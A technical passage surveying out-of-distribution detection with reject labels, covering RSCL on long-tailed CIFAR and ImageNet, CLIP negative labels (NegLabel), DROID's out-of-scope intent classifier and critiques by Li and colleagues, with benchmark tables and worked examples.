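Even an ideal network with a reject label does badly on rare classes, because its reject probability depends on how common each class was in training. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, and an image is 50 times as common within its own class as among the outliers. If the image belongs to the largest class (40.3% of CIFAR-10-LT), the odds that it is in-distribution are 0.403 × 50, or about 20 to 1, and the reject probability is 0.05. If it belongs to the smallest class (0.4%), the odds are 1 to 5 and the reject probability is 0.83. Both probabilities are correct for the training mixture, but the two classes are equally common in the test set.

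Giving the outliers a weight of 0.05 in the loss would lower these reject probabilities to 0.002 and 0.20, but the picture from the rare class would still have the higher one.

Networks trained on long-tailed data also make the opposite mistake of assigning outliers to the common classes. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a reject label with an outlier weight of 0.05 and added one loss for each of the two mistakes. Their method, RSCL, treats the rarest 60% of classes as the tail and the rest as the head.

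RSCL also selects which outliers to train on. For each batch, it draws three times as many outliers as it needs and sorts them by the probability that the network currently gives to the tail classes. (The paper's formula has a logarithm that its description lacks.) The top third resembles the tail classes, the bottom third resembles the head classes, and the middle third is ambiguous. For the first three quarters of training, the network trains on equal numbers from each third, and after that only on the ambiguous outliers.

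The two added losses are contrastive, which means that they compare the features of different images. The tail loss is low when an image of a rare class has features close to those of its own class and far from those of outliers and other rare classes. The head loss is low when an outlier's features lie close to a learned vector for the reject label and far from images of common classes. Both divide similarities by a temperature before taking exponentials, and RSCL lowers this temperature during training:

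τ_c = 0.1 × (1 − √(n_c·e/E))

Here e is the current pass over the data, E is the total number of passes, and n_c is the size of class c divided by the square root of the sum of all squared class sizes. For the largest class of CIFAR-10-LT, n_c is 0.80 and the temperature falls from 0.1 to 0.01. For the smallest class, the temperature falls only to 0.09. A lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the exponential by 2.7 at a temperature of 0.1 and by 22,000 at 0.01, so the loss pushes outliers away from the largest classes much more sharply.

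At test time, the detector thresholds the reject probability. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95 with OOD as the positive class. Every method except softmax confidence used outliers in training. The outliers were 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images for the two CIFAR datasets and pictures of 500 additional ImageNet classes for ImageNet-LT.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
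| Softmax confidence | 68.7% / 75.2% | 61.4% / 83.2% | 53.8% / 90.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.6% / 32.8% | 72.9% / 68.5% | 68.4% / 87.3% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 88.0% / 37.7% | 68.8% / 72.9% | 75.6% / 78.2% |
| Reject label | 89.9% / 32.0% | 72.5% / 69.0% | 75.6% / 75.5% |
| RSCL | 93.5% / 27.7% | 76.1% / 62.9% | 78.9% / 73.0% |

The reject label in the fourth row is the deep abstaining classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues. On the CIFAR datasets it performs about as well as outlier exposure, as in the 2022 comparison on balanced data. On ImageNet-LT its FPR95 is 12 points lower than that of outlier exposure. The training outliers and OOD test images for ImageNet-LT come from different classes in the same large ImageNet collection, and the reject probability should work best when the two are alike. Energy fine-tuning does nearly as well as the reject label on ImageNet-LT but classifies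 only 35.7% of ID images correctly, compared with 39.9% for the reject label, 43.2% for outlier exposure and 46.2% for RSCL.

Much of RSCL's lead over outlier exposure comes from the reject label alone. In the ablations on CIFAR-100-LT, a reject label with an outlier weight of 0.05 and none of RSCL's additions has an FPR95 of 64.9%, which accounts for 3.6 of the 5.7 points by which RSCL beats outlier exposure. Adding both contrastive losses with a fixed temperature and random outliers raises the FPR95 slightly, to 65.8%. Selecting the outliers instead of drawing them at random lowers it to 63.3%, and varying the temperature lowers it further, to 62.9%. The loss weights matter about as much as these last two steps together. Feng and colleagues tried 18 combinations, which gave FPR95s from 62.9% to 66.1% on the same OOD test sets, and used the best one for the main results.

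The gain in classification is clearer. On the tail classes of CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy is 70.4% with RSCL and 60.9% with outlier exposure. RSCL is also slightly more accurate on the head classes.

### Softmax confidence and energy on different networks

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but did not test a reject label trained on outliers. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. The known classes came from CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. They used tests to identify the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

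Softmax confidence was among the best scores for finding misclassified ID images on both VGG-13 and the vision transformer. For detecting OOD images on VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit worked best when the images were close to the known classes. At medium distance, the best scores were energy and those based on the features' position relative to class means and decision boundaries. At the greatest distance, the position-based scores did better than energy. On the vision transformer, most of the best scores at medium and far distance measured how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

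Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this difference to neural collapse, in which a class's features bunch together and line up with that class's weights in the last layer. Collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the transformer. They used eight measurements of collapse, and no OOD data, to predict a shortlist of about eight scores for another convolutional network. The best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did. But a random shortlist of the same length gave at least half of that improvement, and on ImageNet networks and transformers the prediction was about as good as a random choice.

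Whether softmax confidence or the energy score works better also depends on the OOD data. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks with ID as the positive class. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and above 60% for the energy score. On a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the energy score was better than softmax confidence for textures but slightly worse for photographs of unseen ImageNet classes. The choice of network mattered more, since the FPR95 of softmax confidence on those unseen classes was 83.2% with a small ResNet-18 and 56.2% with a very large vision transformer.

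### Thousands of reject labels from a dictionary

CLIP, an image-text model, turns pictures and phrases into vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the names of the K classes. Adding an extra label therefore requires only another name.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, used this to replace the single reject label with 10,000 negative labels. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the words whose vectors are farthest from the names of the known classes. To measure how far a word is, it uses the 5th percentile of the word's distances to the K names, so that a few unusual class names don't decide the result. If cos_k is the match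 with known class k and cos_j the match with negative label j, the score is

S(x) = Σ_k exp(cos_k/τ) / (Σ_k exp(cos_k/τ) + Σ_j exp(cos_j/τ))

with τ = 0.01. The total probability of the negative labels is 1 − S(x), which serves as the reject probability. Mohseni and colleagues had also added up several reject probabilities, but they had to train their reject outputs on outliers. Because the score adds up all the known classes as well, confusing a husky with a malamute doesn't make a dog look out-of-distribution.

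Weak matches with so many words can add up. Suppose a dog photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with every negative label, and the other known classes are negligible. The exponential for "dog" is then 22,026 times as large as that for one negative label, but 10,000 negative labels together still take 31% of the probability, leaving a score of 0.69. If the photograph also has a cosine of 0.30 with one negative label, the score falls to 0.41. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the words into 100 groups and average the groups' scores. The accidental match then affects only one group, and the average falls from 0.995 to 0.991.

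The table gives FPR95 with the ImageNet classes as the known classes and in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class. SUN and Places are collections of scenes. The fine-tuned versions trained CLIP further on ImageNet images, and the others used it unchanged.

| Score on CLIP | Average | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 58.4% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 71.9% |
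| Energy, fine-tuned | 39.9% | 26.1% | 36.0% | 39.9% | 57.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 43.9% | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% |
| Energy | 82.2% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 75.1% | 93.7% |
| Negative labels | 25.4% | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% |

Energy works better than softmax confidence with fine-tuning, but worse without it. Without fine-tuning, energy is nearly useless, probably because CLIP was trained to compare captions with one another, which doesn't tie the overall level of the cosines to a particular list of classes. Negative labels provide the missing comparison, since the log-odds of S(x) are an energy score for the known names minus an energy score for the negative ones.

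The very good result on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, needs some caution because the dictionary used for negative labels contains many species names. Some of these labels may therefore name the test classes or their close relatives. The test is still fair, since a real system could use the same dictionary, but the method may do less well on unknown inputs without a common name. Its FPR95 is more than twenty times as high on textures as on iNaturalist.

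Jiang and colleagues also give a simple argument for using many labels. If each negative label independently matches 5% of ID pictures and 10% of OOD pictures, counting the matches gives an FPR95 of about 32% with 100 labels and almost zero with 1,000. With real words, adding labels eventually stops helping, because their meanings overlap and the words farthest from the ID labels are chosen first. FPR95 was 36.1% with 1,000 labels, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. Choosing 10,000 words at random instead of by distance gave an FPR95 of 34.7%.

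*NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detection, using a language model to propose candidates. It then keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known labels. Taken literally, this rule is too weak. If the known classes are "dog" and "truck", it could select "puppy" because a puppy is very unlike a truck.

### Out-of-scope requests and "I don't know" tokens

A customer-service assistant sorts requests into a list of intents, such as blocking a card, and should notice when a request fits none of them. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trained a (K+1)-way classifier for this task on top of two fixed sentence encoders, which turn text into vectors. Each pass over the data included 500 unrelated questions as outliers and 500 artificial outliers, each made by mixing the vectors of two requests with different intents.

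The classifier accepts a request only if its best known intent has a probability of at least 0.7 in the (K+1)-way softmax. This probability is the score s2, the probability of being in-distribution multiplied by the certainty about the class. A request that fits two known intents equally well therefore also counts as out of scope. The rule is stricter than argmax, since an intent with a probability of at least 0.7 always beats the reject label. Rashwan and colleagues found that adding the threshold improved the detection of unknown requests without harming the classification of known ones.

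The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. Each score is an average over tests in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents were known. CLINC-150 covers 150 intents from many areas, and BANKING77 covers 77 from banking.

| Method | Trained on outliers | CLINC-150, known | CLINC-150, unknown | BANKING77, known | BANKING77, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
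| Softmax confidence | no | 69.2% | 62.3% | 69.6% | 43.9% |
| Earlier (K+1)-way classifier | yes | 80.8% | 84.7% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| DA-ADB | no | 84.5% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| DROID | yes | 93.7% | 95.9% | 87.4% | 94.1% |

Both classifiers with a reject label beat softmax confidence by a wide margin. But DA-ADB, which learns a boundary around each intent without any outliers, beats the earlier (K+1)-way classifier on every measure, so the label alone can't explain DROID's lead. The choice of encoder also has a large effect. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, replacing an encoder adapted to customer requests with a general one lowered F1 on known intents from 90.8% to 65.6%.

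The scores for unknown requests also look better than they are. When a quarter of CLINC-150's intents are known, 4,560 of the 5,700 test requests are unknown, so a program that rejected every request would have an F1 of 88.9% on the unknown class. The earlier (K+1)-way classifier reaches 90.3%.

Rashwan and colleagues write that they chose the threshold on in-distribution data alone, but they also describe a validation set with 221 unrelated questions. They probably used those questions to choose the threshold. With known requests alone, the best threshold would be zero, because every rejection would be an error.

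Language models that write text choose each token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that nearly always contains the right one. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds a token that stands for a lack of knowledge. Further training on ordinary text moves probability to this token where the model is uncertain, so the method needs no outliers or uncertainty labels. A model about to answer a question wrongly with "Germany" should produce the new token instead. The token is closer to the reserve in Deep Gamblers than to a reject label trained on outliers, because it indicates uncertainty about which answer is right, whereas "none of these" means that every available answer is wrong.

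### The objection that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on known classes. Such a network learns what separates those classes from one another, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. When they trained a small network on automobiles and trucks, it classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

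To test how much information a network's features contain, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of real ID and OOD images, although a practical detector would not have those OOD images. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect when the OOD images came from unseen ImageNet classes. A detector that measures distances between features improved by over 10 points on average when the researchers used OOD data to select the most useful feature directions. But the directions that helped with one OOD dataset hurt with others, so a detector's designer can't choose them in advance.

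The language example is less convincing. The network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI. But the same three labels apply to SNLI, so a user would want the network to accept these pairs.

The objection also applies to outlier exposure, because the network can still choose only among the known classes. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that were corrupted or came from other collections. A detector that treats unusual pictures as unknown can therefore make the classifier worse at classifying unusual pictures of known classes.

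They call an added class the most natural way to correct the mismatch, but doubt that it works in practice. In their test, they used keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and trained the reject label on cups and skyscrapers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This shows that a reject label can fail on inputs that look more like a known class than like any outlier. The test is only weak evidence about labels trained on broad collections, because it used just two kinds of outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that increasing the number of kinds from ten to thirty made a clear difference for outlier exposure.

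They use another example to criticise density models, but it also shows that a reject label can do better or much worse than a density model, depending on its training outliers. ID inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be in-distribution, and its AUROC is 0.86. A classifier with a reject label, trained on outliers centred on 2, would learn the ratio of the two densities and reach 0.92, the best possible AUROC. If its training outliers were centred on −2 instead, it would learn to accept large numbers, and its AUROC would be 0.08.

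Li and colleagues recommend an added class only where the training outliers represent what the system will encounter, and they doubt that this is possible for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new things. Very broad training data may reduce this problem. Networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection before learning the thousand known classes were much better at detecting ImageNet classes outside that thousand, whose pictures come from the same collection. CLIP's web-scale training probably gives the negative labels a similar advantage, since many of the "unknown" classes in these tests are unknown only in the sense that they are missing from the list of K names.
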